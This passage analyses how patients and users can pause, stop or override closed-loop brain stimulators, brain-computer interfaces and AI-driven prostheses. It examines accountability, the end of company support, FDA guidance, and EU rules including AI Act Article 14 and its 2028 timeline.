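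Kellmeyer and colleagues see an "accountability gap" when a system acts without involving its user. The programmer, the company and the regulator all contributed to the outcome, but none of them chose it. Implanted heart defibrillators already raise this problem. Kellmeyer and colleagues cite observational studies in which up to 13% of patients received unnecessary shocks, over which they had no control. Arguably, engineers remain accountable because they decided how much freedom to give the algorithm, but this argument is more convincing for a fixed rule than for a system whose behavior its engineers cannot fully predict.

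In a 2017 article in *Science*, Jens Clausen and colleagues called for semi-autonomous neuroprostheses to include a veto. A veto makes it easier to assign responsibility for harm, because a person could then have prevented it. But a manufacturer could also add a stop command that nobody can use in time, then blame the user for not using it.

Suppose a robotic arm swings toward a friend's cup of hot tea, and its user can stop it with a glance that takes about a second and a half. She shares responsibility for the spill if the movement lasts three seconds and she is watching, but not if it lasts half a second or the eye tracker has lost track of her eyes. Even when she could have stopped it, failing to stop a movement she did not intend is usually less serious than starting it on purpose.

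Other people may be partly or wholly to blame. Brown and colleagues argue that those responsible for training Janet are partly responsible for the harm if they leave her unprepared. In another of their examples, a clinician accidentally lowers the maximum current Janet's stimulator can deliver. Later, she starts to shake while pouring coffee, tries and fails to raise the stimulation, and burns her husband's hand. She has done nothing wrong, but showing this afterward would require a record of her command, the device's response and the change in settings.

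More involvement can burden users. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* warns that keeping users in the loop makes them responsible for understanding how the device behaves in different situations. Kellmeyer and colleagues expect that some people with epilepsy might prefer to hand over the decisions because a device's warnings disrupt their routines. They would give up some responsibility along with some control, and could reasonably want to give up both.

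### When a company ends the treatment

A stop control offers no protection when someone else ends a treatment that the patient wants. NeuroVista, the company behind a seizure-warning implant tested in Australia, ran out of money, and the trial's participants had to give up their devices. Jessica Hamzelou reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2023 that one participant, Rita Leggett, tried to buy hers, but surgeons removed it against her wishes.

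The right to refuse treatment gives a patient in her position some protection, because removing an implant requires surgery, which a competent person may refuse. But the right does not oblige a failed company to supply batteries, software or repairs. A patient who refused removal could be left with a device that no longer worked and nobody to call if it caused an infection.

Tesink and colleagues discuss the possibility that a closed-loop device could become part of its user's agency. They argue that it could then no longer infringe her rights, because people generally hold such rights only against others. Forced removal would also become more serious, since the company would be taking away part of how she thinks and acts along with its equipment. At least one woman in the Australian trial regarded the implant as part of herself.

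Support can also end when a trial does. About a third of the researchers whom Muñoz and colleagues interviewed raised this concern, and one said the biggest issue at the time was the cost of maintaining or replacing the device. Insurers may refuse to pay if the FDA has not approved stimulation for the patient's condition. People with Tourette's syndrome are especially likely to face replacement costs, because they need strong currents that drain the battery quickly.

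One team thought it best to give participants rechargeable stimulators that do not sense brain activity, with batteries that might last about nine years. Participants would keep their stimulation but lose adaptive control, even if they preferred it. Muñoz and colleagues suggest that funders could provide extra money and manufacturers could cover some of the costs. Before surgery, while they can still refuse the implant, volunteers would do well to ask who will pay for the next battery.

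## What the US regulator asks for

Patients can pause an algorithm only if the manufacturer has built a way to do it. The FDA reviews most implants before doctors can use them, so it has more power than a clinic to insist on such a control. In its published guidance on closed-loop devices, the FDA recommends several protections for people who need to take over from an algorithm. But most of this guidance is not binding, and the FDA wrote much of it with hospital machines in mind.

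### Regulations, guidance and standards

Acts of Congress and FDA regulations set the binding requirements. For example, a manufacturer must run a quality system that covers how it designs and checks its devices. In guidance, the FDA explains how it thinks manufacturers can meet such requirements. Manufacturers may use another approach if it satisfies the law, and "should" in guidance means recommended but not required. A recognized standard is a technical document, usually from an international body, that the FDA accepts as a way to show that a device meets a requirement. Following one is generally voluntary.

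The FDA's 2021 guidance on implanted BCIs shows how regulations, standards and guidance work together for one small part, the plug on a lead that passes through the skin. A regulation requires a design that prevents anyone from accidentally connecting the patient to mains power. It refers to an international standard from 1988, amended in the 1990s, but in the guidance the FDA says it will accept conformity with a newer edition instead. The guidance cites no comparable regulation on how a user stops the device.

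Guidance can still influence what manufacturers build, because FDA reviewers may ask them to justify leaving out something it recommends. Once the FDA has approved an implant with a pause button, the manufacturer would normally need further approval to remove the button, because the change would affect safety.

### Routes to patients

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines how a device reaches the market, according to the FDA's *Regulatory Overview for Neurological Devices*.

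| Device | Usual route | What the FDA considers first |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulators for Parkinson's disease and epilepsy | Premarket approval (class III), with supplements for later changes | Evidence that the device is safe and effective |
| Deep brain stimulation for OCD | Humanitarian device exemption | Evidence of safety and probable benefit for a small group of patients |
| Implanted BCIs in trials | Investigational device exemption | Whether the expected benefits justify the risks of the study |
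| Some complex powered arms | Class II: De Novo for a new type, 510(k) for later devices like it | Evidence for the new type, or similarity to a device already on sale |
| Most powered hands and knees | Class I | Usually nothing before sale, though general rules on manufacturing and labeling apply |

A prosthetic hand that tightens its grip automatically can therefore go on sale without the FDA first examining how the wearer releases the grip. An error in a prosthetic hand is usually less dangerous than one in a brain implant, but a wearer holding a hot drink still depends on the release command.

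Implanted BCIs face stricter rules even while they are experimental. The FDA generally considers them significant-risk devices, so researchers need its permission for a trial, approval from an ethics board and each participant's informed consent. Federal rules require researchers to tell participants that they may leave at any time without penalty. This right is binding, but it covers leaving the study as a whole and does not ensure that someone can stop a robotic arm halfway through a reach.

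In late 2026, these trial rules still applied to Neuralink's pivotal trial and to Paradromics' early feasibility study.

### A guidance document written for hospitals

The FDA's main advice on automatic control is its September 2023 guidance on physiologic closed-loop devices. These devices measure something in the body and automatically deliver energy, drugs or gas to adjust it or keep it steady. The FDA developed the guidance partly from a 2015 workshop on critical care. Its examples include anesthesia machines, ventilators, insulin systems and devices that control blood pressure or body temperature.

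The FDA states only that elements of the guidance "may be applicable" to implants such as neurostimulators and pacemakers. It adds that these implants may raise other issues, such as long-term use, which the guidance does not cover. Manufacturers have to decide which recommendations suit their device and justify the choice.

This caution is reasonable because a trained professional watches an anesthesia machine for a few hours, while an adaptive brain stimulator runs for years, sometimes while the user is asleep. But it leaves makers of brain stimulators without a clear list of recommendations to follow. A robotic arm appears to fall outside the guidance, since it does not regulate anything in the user's body.

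### Fallback modes and the user's right to take over

The FDA takes its definition of a fallback mode from IEC 60601-1-10, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for closed-loop controllers. Clause 3.11 applies the term only when a device stops operating because it has detected a fault, so a pause by the patient is not a fallback mode. The FDA also recommends following the standard's clauses on how fallback modes should work and on usability, alarms and logs.

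The standard belongs to a family written for medical electrical equipment in general. A different series, ISO 14708, covers the implanted parts of active implants, and the FDA repeatedly cites its section on neurostimulators in the BCI guidance. Manufacturers of brain stimulators therefore have to combine advice from both.

The FDA gives the example of a drug-delivery device that switches to a fallback mode when its sensor becomes disconnected. The device alerts the user and continues to deliver the drug at a predetermined level. It also shows how much it has already given, the patient's recent vital signs, why it changed modes and how to fix the problem. Before automatic delivery resumes, the device prompts the user to enter what they gave in the meantime, so that it can stay within its safety limits.

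The FDA recommends that nothing impede the user from safely taking over the therapy while a device is in a fallback mode. This recommendation does not cover a patient who wants to take over when the algorithm has detected no fault. The FDA addresses that situation mainly in its training advice, which recommends that users learn how to leave an automated mode if the therapy does not seem right. The advice implies that users can leave the mode, but it does not specify how quickly the device should respond or what state it should enter.

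"User" can mean a doctor, a nurse, a patient or another carer. An anesthetist who takes over from a machine can do its job by hand, but a patient with a brain stimulator usually can't. For the patient, taking over means returning to settings a clinician chose earlier.

The FDA also asks manufacturers to consider how quickly people can react, whether they can reach the controls and what training they need. If the instructions rely on users to recognize a danger and intervene, the manufacturer should provide test results showing that this is adequate protection. Suppose 20 patients try to pause a stimulator during a simulated problem and six can't do it in time. A manual that tells patients to press pause would not be enough, and the manufacturer would need a simpler control, a lower limit on the current or an automatic response. This may be the guidance's most valuable recommendation for patients,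 because it calls for testing the override with the people who will depend on it.

### Entering and leaving automatic control

Entrance criteria are the information a device needs before it starts automatic control. For an adaptive stimulator, they might include a clear brain signal and limits the clinician has tested. Exit criteria are what the device tells the user when automatic control ends. A patient would want to know which fixed level the stimulator has returned to and why.

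The FDA suggests several limits on what a device delivers: a maximum and minimum, a total over time, a maximum rate of change, and a maximum overshoot of the target. Approved brain stimulators already have some of these, such as Medtronic's limits on the current and NeuroPace's optional daily cap. The recommendation does not specify how tight the limits should be, so a device could follow it and still rely mostly on the clinician's judgment.

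Users should also receive a warning when the device is approaching its safe limits or can no longer work as intended. One of the FDA's examples is a device that has been delivering its maximum for longer than expected without reaching its goal. Such a warning could have helped the patients in Berlin whose adaptive stimulation was stuck at its upper limit when they came for their first follow-up.

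The FDA similarly recommends alerting users to faults, so that they know when a device has entered a fallback mode. With NeuroPace's implant, which reached the market about a decade before the guidance, the alert goes to the doctor's database, so the patient may not know about the fault.

### Recording every intervention

The FDA recommends that closed-loop devices keep a log detailed enough to find the cause of a failure. It suggests recording mode changes, the number of automatic adjustments and clinician interventions, and any input to the user interface, which would include a patient pressing pause.

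Such a log could show details that ADAPT-PD, the main trial of Medtronic's adaptive stimulation, left unclear, such as who paused the algorithm and for how long. A clinic could then notice that a patient switched out of automatic control every afternoon and ask why.

A log can also be used against the patient, as the man in Virginia found when he asked for clearance to drive. The FDA recommends that the labeling explain a device's logging features and who has access to them. It doesn't recommend giving patients a copy or a say in who sees the log.

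### How automation can weaken its user

The guidance lists four hazards that arise when a machine takes over part of a person's work. The examples here apply them to brain stimulators.

| Hazard | Meaning | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Believing automated information without checking it | A doctor assumes that recordings the software has not flagged contain no seizures |
| Complacency | Monitoring the device less often or less carefully | A patient stops carrying a handset he has rarely needed |
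| Loss of situational awareness | Knowing less about the state of the patient or the device | Rising current hides the progress of the disease |
| Skill degradation | Losing the ability to make decisions that the device now makes | A patient no longer recognizes when her stimulation is too strong |

Operators can lose awareness of a patient's condition even when the algorithm is working well. A ventilator that automatically supplies more oxygen can keep a patient's blood oxygen normal while their lungs get worse, so the oxygen alarm stays silent. The FDA therefore recommends showing how much therapy the device is delivering now and has delivered in the past. For an adaptive stimulator, a chart of the stimulation current over several months could show it climbing steadily toward the upper limit while there was still time to change the treatment.

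The FDA says trainees may need to experience complacency, misplaced trust and failed alarms in practice sessions so that they learn to respond. In *Keeping the Patient in the Loop*, a commentary on the draft guidance, Lenz (2022) noted this emphasis on training and observed that clinical testing did not appear to be a major focus. The final guidance also gives no specific recommendations for clinical studies, but it advises manufacturers who run them to collect data on how users respond to faults and fallback modes.

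For a patient with an implant, training cannot fully replace data from months of use at home. A practice session can show that the patient is able to pause the device that day, but not whether they will still remember how months later, keep the handset charged and notice when they need it.

### What the guidance leaves out about machine learning

The FDA says the 2023 guidance is not intended to give specific recommendations on machine learning. The agency asks manufacturers to discuss any learned controller with it before applying, through a process called a Q-Submission. In the application, they should describe the model, how they trained it, and how they divided the data between training and testing. They should also explain why the people in the data represent the intended patients.

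A manufacturer could answer all of these questions about a model frozen before sale, but they are less useful for a controller that keeps learning inside the patient. The FDA does not address whether such a controller may learn from when the patient pauses the therapy, or whether it should also stop learning during a pause.

The guidance is more useful for controllers that follow fixed rules. The FDA warns that a rule tested with one adjustment an hour may work differently when an algorithm applies it more often. Clinicians traditionally adjust deep brain stimulation during visits, while an adaptive stimulator can change the current several times a minute. Evidence that a constant current is safe therefore doesn't show that rapid changes up to that current are safe, which is one reason Medtronic needed a trial.

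### How the FDA approved adaptive stimulation

In February 2025, the FDA approved Medtronic's adaptive stimulation as supplement 478 to an approval from July 1997, which originally covered only tremor. Medtronic therefore did not need a new approval for a new device. The FDA reviewed a clinical trial and published a 59-page summary of the evidence, but it did not get a recommendation from an outside advisory panel.

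Medtronic had built the adaptive feature into the implant and its screens into the patient's app in advance, so patients with a compatible version did not need a new handset. The FDA called the ability to pause "an important feature" of the app.

The FDA approved a system with much of what its guidance recommends: limits on the output, a way for the patient to leave automatic control and a fixed stimulation level to return to. The trial mainly tested adaptive stimulation, not the pause. Its main measure was how long each day patients' symptoms were well controlled, which doesn't show how many could have paused the algorithm quickly when they needed to.

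The approval also does not require other companies to copy Medtronic's pause. The FDA has approved NeuroPace's brain implant, which lets patients stop stimulation only with a magnet, and clinicians can disable that function.

### When the patient's control fails

Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA after a device goes on sale. A serious problem can lead to a recall, which for an implant may mean new instructions or a software update instead of removal.

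In 2023, Abbott recalled its Proclaim and Infinity stimulators because some patients could not take them out of MRI mode. The Infinity is used for deep brain stimulation. Patients use a handheld controller to put the implant into this mode before a scan, and stimulation stays off until the controller switches it back. If the controller had lost its connection to the implant, patients could be left without treatment and might need surgery to replace the stimulator. The FDA placed the recall in its most serious class.

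In that case, stimulation stopped as intended but did not restart. An override that depends on a wireless handset therefore needs a backup way to restart stimulation as well as to stop it, particularly because losing stimulation can be dangerous for some people with Parkinson's disease.

Reports to the FDA are better evidence that a failure can happen than of how often it does. Many events go unreported, and the reports don't include the number of people who used the device without trouble. Problems with the pause function may be especially easy to miss. A patient who can't find the button during an hour of involuntary movements may blame the disease, and if the button works, there is no malfunction to report. The FDA's closed-loop guidance suggests using device logs in these reports, including for errors in how people use automation. A log could show that the patient opened the app three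 times and never reached the pause screen.

### Brain–computer interfaces without a recommended stop

The FDA's 2021 BCI guidance covers implants for people with paralysis or amputation. It does not cover scalp-cap systems such as the UCLA copilot. The agency calls it a "leapfrog" guidance, meaning that it offers initial thoughts on a technology still in development.

The guidance contains no recommendation that users be able to stop, veto or override a BCI. It comes closest in its list of what manufacturers should describe when they ask to begin a trial:

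- the functions for turning the device on and off and switching between programs
- every button and switch on the patient's and physician's control units
- all alerts, and when the user receives them
- all built-in safety features

An FDA reviewer could notice from these descriptions that a robotic arm had no stop command. But a manufacturer could provide every description on the list accurately for an arm that only a researcher could switch off.

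Other recommendations protect users indirectly. The risk analysis should show that no single component failure causes an unacceptable risk. If a user stops an arm by glancing to the side, for example, the manufacturer would have to consider what happens when the eye tracker fails. When a BCI controls a wheelchair or an artificial limb, the FDA also asks manufacturers to account for software hazards, including those that arise when the algorithm changes.

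The FDA usually does not require formal tests of whether people can operate the device safely for early trials. It suggests using these trials to gather first impressions of usability, and it may ask for more data before the device goes on sale. The lighter requirement helps small research teams begin, but the first participants may rely on a stop control that nobody has formally tested with users like them.

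The FDA recommends studying BCIs at home because laboratory conditions may not reveal all the risks. It notes that a carer may have to start the system, maintain it, monitor the user and call the physician. The FDA does not include stopping the system among these tasks, although a carer may be the only person in the room who can do it.

For most trials, the FDA also suggests enrolling people who can communicate by speaking or typing on a computer, and who can therefore tell researchers that something is wrong. This criterion would exclude some of the people who most need a speech interface, though manufacturers may propose a different one with a clinical justification. A trial that included people who can't speak or type would need another way for them to ask for a stop.

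### Changing the algorithm after approval

A manufacturer normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a significant change to an approved device. This is impractical for AI software, because developers may want to retrain it often. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes an alternative, in which the agency reviews planned changes in advance.

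A predetermined change control plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their likely effects, according to Vecchione in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. According to Brown and Szewczyk (2025) in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, this applies to the three main routes to market: premarket approval, 510(k) and De Novo. Changes outside the plan can still require a new application.

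How well the plan protects a user's ability to override the device depends on the tests it includes. Suppose an updated BCI decoder recognizes 93% of movement commands, up from 90%, but only 90% of stop commands, down from 95%. If the plan tests only overall accuracy, the update might pass because people give far more movement commands than stop commands, even though the device would miss twice as many stop commands as before. A plan could prevent this by requiring that no update make the stop command less reliable.

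A change control plan is an arrangement between the manufacturer and the FDA, and the user's agreement to a change is not one of its three parts. Whether someone can decline an update may therefore depend on how it is installed. A patient whose implant can only be updated at a clinic can refuse to go, but a decoder on an external computer could be updated overnight without the user doing anything. Someone who had spent months learning to use the old decoder might find the new one harder to control, even if it worked better for most people.

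Manufacturers could let users postpone an update or return to the previous version. They would then have to keep older versions safe and supported, which costs money and may be impossible when an update fixes a security flaw. They would also need to know which version each person was using. RAPS (2024), an organization for regulatory professionals, reported that the FDA added a section on version control when it first finalized the guidance in December 2024.

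If an update changes what a stimulator may do to the brain, the clinic should explain it and ask for consent before anyone installs it, even if the FDA reviewed the change in advance.

### AI guidance still in progress

The FDA had not completed its wider guidance on AI when it published its plans for fiscal 2026. The agency's draft on AI-enabled devices, announced in the Federal Register, covers design, development and the evidence manufacturers should submit. The FDA put the final version on its B-list, which has lower priority than its A-list. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October 2026 that AI was among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027.

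The FDA is at an earlier stage with generative AI, which produces new content such as text. In August 2026, it asked in a discussion paper how it should assess the risks of medical devices that use generative AI, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterward (FDA, 2026). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper organizes risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of an error would be. The Chamber, a business lobby whose members include device manufacturers, supports this approach but wants the FDA to refine it.

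The first question could give manufacturers a reason to build in user control. A speech interface that uses a language model and waits for the user's approval acts less independently than one that speaks immediately. If the FDA treated the interface that waits as lower risk, its manufacturer might have to provide less evidence. The agency would then need to check that approval was a real safeguard, because a user who accepts every suggestion to keep up with a conversation is barely supervising the device.

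## European and international rules

The EU's AI Act is a binding law that mentions a "stop" button, which the FDA's guidance on BCIs does not recommend. This provision will not apply to medical devices until August 2028, and it will not cover every device that adjusts itself. Brain stimulators that follow fixed rules probably fall only under the EU's general device rules, which leave the design of the off switch largely to the manufacturer.

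### Device rules without a stop button

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has applied to devices sold in the EU since May 2021. A manufacturer must show that its device meets the general safety and performance requirements in the regulation's first annex. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent organization called a notified body checks the evidence.

None of these requirements specifically gives patients a way to pause or switch off an implant. Several affect it indirectly.

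| What the manufacturer must do | What it could mean for override |
|---|---|
| Reduce risks through safe design first, then through protective measures such as alarms, and only then through warnings and training | Telling patients to press "off" is no substitute for a safer design |
| Consider users' training and, where relevant, their medical and physical condition | Someone with tremor must be able to work the handset |
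| Deliver energy accurately, and prevent or indicate dangerous errors in the amount | The device needs limits on its current and a warning when something is wrong |
| Minimize the risks of a device that nobody can maintain, including a control mechanism that becomes less accurate | A sensor that drifts over the years should not mislead the algorithm |
| Warn when a battery on which the patient's safety depends is running low | The patient can act before stimulation stops |

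A manufacturer could conclude from these requirements that patients need a pause button, because an algorithm can respond to a false reading. It could instead argue that narrow limits on the current provide enough protection, or that an off button is itself a hazard for people who depend on stimulation. The notified body judges the argument, so two stimulators could both meet the requirements but give patients very different controls.

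ISO 14708-3, the international standard for implanted neurostimulators, provides little guidance on user override. ISO's *Implants for surgery* (2015), a draft of the current edition, covers programmers and software as well as the implant, but none of its clause headings concerns switching off. The clause on unintended effects, where such a requirement might belong, adds no requirements to those in the general standard for active implants. The draft is much more specific about heat, limiting the thermal dose to the brain to one-twentieth of that allowed for muscle.

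One clause of ISO 14708-3 is relevant to the patient's handset because it requires manufacturers to assess whether interference or a poor wireless connection could harm the patient, and to control that risk. For example, a pause command might fail to reach the implant. The standard appears to leave decisions about the off switch to each manufacturer's risk analysis. ISO (2017) published the final version and confirmed it in August 2026, and CEN/CENELEC's *EN ISO 14708-3:2022* (2022) is the European edition.

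### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act applies alongside the MDR, and its strictest duties cover the AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text on human oversight. The provider, which for a medical device is the manufacturer, must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to this task must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

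- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Reversing an output works well for a speech interface that shows a sentence before speaking it. A stimulator's user depends more on being able to interrupt the device, because nobody can reverse current it has already delivered.

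The words "in a safe state" are especially useful for neurotechnology. A manufacturer required only to provide a stop button might design it to cut all stimulation, which can be dangerous. Halting in a safe state could instead mean returning to a fixed current or, for a robotic arm holding hot tea, putting the cup down first. Article 14 does not define a safe state or set a time limit for reaching one, so manufacturers will have to justify their choices.

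The duty also covers a system that is working as designed, because a person overseeing a high-risk AI system in the EU should be able to stop it for any reason. The FDA's advice on taking over therapy, by contrast, mostly concerns a device that has detected a fault.

A manufacturer may meet its oversight duty by building measures into the system, specifying measures for the organization that uses it, or both. Telling clinics to review recordings every month, for example, would be weak oversight of a stimulator that changes its current many times a day, because the clinic could not interrupt a harmful change while it was happening.

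### When the overseer is the patient

Article 14 is written for cases where the manufacturer supplies the system to a "deployer", which arranges the oversight. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, reproduces the legal definition of a deployer as a person or body using an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. Someone who uses a brain stimulator at home is therefore probably not a deployer.

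The EU's medical device rules and its AI Act treat patients differently. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025) notes in non-binding guidance that a "user" under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) can be a lay person, and that manufacturers cannot treat "user" and "deployer" as equivalent. Recital 13 of the AI Act (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 13 Deployer*) states that a system may affect people other than its deployer. Patients are among those people, even when they operate the handset themselves.

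The hospital that programs the implant is a more likely deployer. Under the Act, it would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A neurologist has the competence but would not be with the patient if stimulation went wrong at night, and the patient may be manic, asleep or unaware that the device has acted.

The hospital could divide oversight by giving the patient an immediate pause control and asking a clinician to monitor the logs and settings. Article 14 permits this but does not clearly require it. Oversight has to be effective while the system is in use, and an implant stays in use long after the patient leaves the clinic. This is the best argument against a manufacturer who might claim that a stop control on the clinician's programmer is enough.

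A person who buys a prosthesis privately may have no deployer. If the system is high-risk, the manufacturer must still design it for effective oversight, but the five abilities in Article 14 concern how the manufacturer supplies the system to a deployer. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding ruling on what the wearer could demand in that case.

### Does a fixed threshold count as AI?

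These rules apply only to devices that are AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines an AI system as one that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". It may adapt after deployment but does not have to.

Medtronic's adaptive stimulator acts autonomously, but it does not seem to infer anything, because it follows thresholds that a clinician set. The Act's introduction excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so Medtronic's algorithm probably falls outside the Act. The same reasoning applies to NeuroPace's detectors.

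However, a system without machine learning may still count as AI under the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act. It lists types of AI for the organizations that assess them, including expert systems and systems based on search and optimization. A stimulator that searched for its own best settings would be much closer to the Act's definition than one that compares a reading with a threshold. The list also has a category for systems that learn from their environment, which would fit a stimulator trained by reinforcement learning.

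Walking can produce a false reading in a stimulator with a fixed threshold or in one with a trained model, and the patient may need to pause either. Yet Article 14 would apply only to the stimulator with the trained model. This distinction is defensible because a fixed rule is predictable, but predictability does little to help a patient whose clinician chose the wrong threshold.

### Which AI systems are high-risk

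According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), AI in a medical device is high-risk if it is itself a regulated product or a safety component of one, and if that product needs an independent assessment. The device's risk class under the MDR usually determines whether it needs this assessment. MDCG lists ordinary class I devices as not high-risk, and AI devices in classes IIa, IIb and III as high-risk. Active implants are in class III.

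A component can count as a safety component because its purpose is to prevent harm or because its failure would endanger someone. In the Commission's example, software that makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently has no safety purpose, but it qualifies if its failure could cause carbon monoxide to form. Software that only schedules the heating does not qualify if the worst its failure could do is leave the house cold.

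The Digital Omnibus added a similar distinction to the Act. AI is a safety component if its failure would endanger health, but not if it is used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance or convenience. A manufacturer therefore could not avoid the classification by calling automatic grasping a convenience if a failure could spill boiling water. The Commission's draft also counts timing errors as failures, so AI that made a hand release its grip too late could be a safety component.

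Some devices might also be high-risk because the Act separately lists emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. A stimulator that used a trained model to detect sadness might qualify. A movement decoder probably would not, because an intention to close the hand does not resemble the Act's examples, such as anger and amusement.

### August 2028, with exceptions

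Under the original Act, the high-risk duties would have reached medical devices in August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, set two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's third annex, which include emotion recognition
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws in its first annex, which include the MDR

The August 2028 date therefore applies to most AI-based stimulators, BCIs and prostheses. The EU justified the delay mainly by saying that technical standards and national supervisory authorities were late.

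A manufacturer that lawfully sells even one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model afterward without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Two patients who receive AI-based implants on the same day in 2030 could therefore have different protection, depending on when each model first went on sale. This exemption could also discourage manufacturers from redesigning old models, even to give them a better stop control.

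The Commission can also limit some of the AI Act's duties, including human oversight, where existing product laws already protect people at least as well. By 2 August 2027 it must specify where they do, so that manufacturers need not do the same work twice. It would have difficulty showing that the MDR already provides an equivalent to the "stop" button, since the regulation does not explicitly require one.

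A larger change may come from a revision of the MDR. In December 2025, the Commission proposed simplifying the device rules, and the Parliament and the Council decide jointly on the proposal (European Parliament, 2025). Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center explains that under the proposal, the Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to AI medical devices. The Commission could later add AI requirements to device law, and the law firm Gleiss Lutz notes that the Commission would then have to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account.

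Negotiators on the Digital Omnibus decided in May 2026 to keep medical devices fully under the AI Act. The industry association MedTech Europe described this as a victory for the Council over the Parliament, which had wanted to move the AI requirements into product laws, and it now regards the MDR revision as the way to reopen the question. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) also expects the question to be debated mainly in that revision. If the requirements did move, the effect on patients would depend largely on whether, and how soon, the Commission wrote a stop requirement into device law.

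### Consent and withdrawal

In November 2025, UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It is not legally binding, but it addresses companies and research organizations as well as governments, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. It covers devices from design to disposal. Its subjects include transparency, consent and the protection of vulnerable groups, according to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics of neurotechnology*.

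On agency, the Recommendation draws attention to products that can influence behavior or foster dependency, and calls for clearer oversight of them (CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology*). UNESCO official Dafna Feinholz summarized the aim to UN News (2025): "We need to control what they do". A government could use the Recommendation as the basis for a law on stop controls, but a patient could not use it to make a manufacturer provide such controls.

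The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997 lets patients withdraw consent to a medical intervention at any time. It binds only the countries that have ratified it, and Germany and the United Kingdom have not. According to the official commentary, a doctor may have to continue an operation if stopping midway would seriously endanger the patient. The same reasoning could justify a stimulator that lowers its current gradually after its user presses "off", provided that it does stop.

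Volunteers in European device trials may also withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The Digital Omnibus extended the AI Act's rules on real-world testing to AI in medical devices. These rules require that the system's decisions can be reversed or disregarded. People who test an experimental decoder under these rules could therefore have a clearer right to override it than people who later buy the finished product.

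China's 2024 ethics guidelines for BCI research advise researchers not to replace or weaken human decision-making until the technology has proved better than people and society has accepted it. This advice would discourage a BCI that chose goals for its user, but it does not require a stop command.

### A prosthetic arm sold in 2029

Suppose a company launches a motorized arm in the EU in March 2029. Electrodes on the skin read the wearer's muscle signals, a trained model predicts the intended grip, and the hand closes by itself when it senses an object. The model is an AI system and the launch comes after the August 2028 deadline, so whether Article 14 applies depends on the arm's device class.

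| Version of the arm | Likely class | Does Article 14 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Muscle electrodes only | I | Probably not |
| Also stimulates the skin electrically to convey touch | IIa or higher | Yes |
| Controlled by a brain implant | III | Yes |
| Either of the last two, if the same model was on sale before 2 August 2028 | IIa to III | Not until the design changes significantly |

The basic arm is probably in class I because it is worn outside the body and does not deliver energy to the body. Software that drives a device takes the device's class. The MDR's class III rule for closed-loop treatments covers only those with a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines the treatment, and an arm that reads a command to close the hand does not diagnose anything.

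The company would still have to reduce the basic arm's risks under the MDR, including the risk that the hand will not let go. It may also have to follow EU machinery law, which applies to medical devices that are also machines when its requirements are more specific than the MDR's. That law, written largely for factories and workshops, requires machinery to have a control that brings it safely to a complete stop. The wearer of a motorized arm may therefore get a stop control if the arm counts as a machine.

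For the arm with a brain implant, the company would also have to make sure that the wearer or another overseer knows when the algorithm is controlling the grip, can overrule it, and can stop the arm in a safe state. A stop should probably leave the hand holding whatever it had grasped, so the company would need a separate release command.

The rehabilitation hospital that supplied this arm might count as the deployer and assign oversight to a therapist. The therapist could check the decoder's errors at each visit, but only the wearer, or someone beside them, could stop a bad movement at dinner. If the EU adopts the proposed MDR revision before the launch, Article 14 would no longer apply directly to any version of the arm, and the company's duties would depend on the rules the Commission had adopted in its place.
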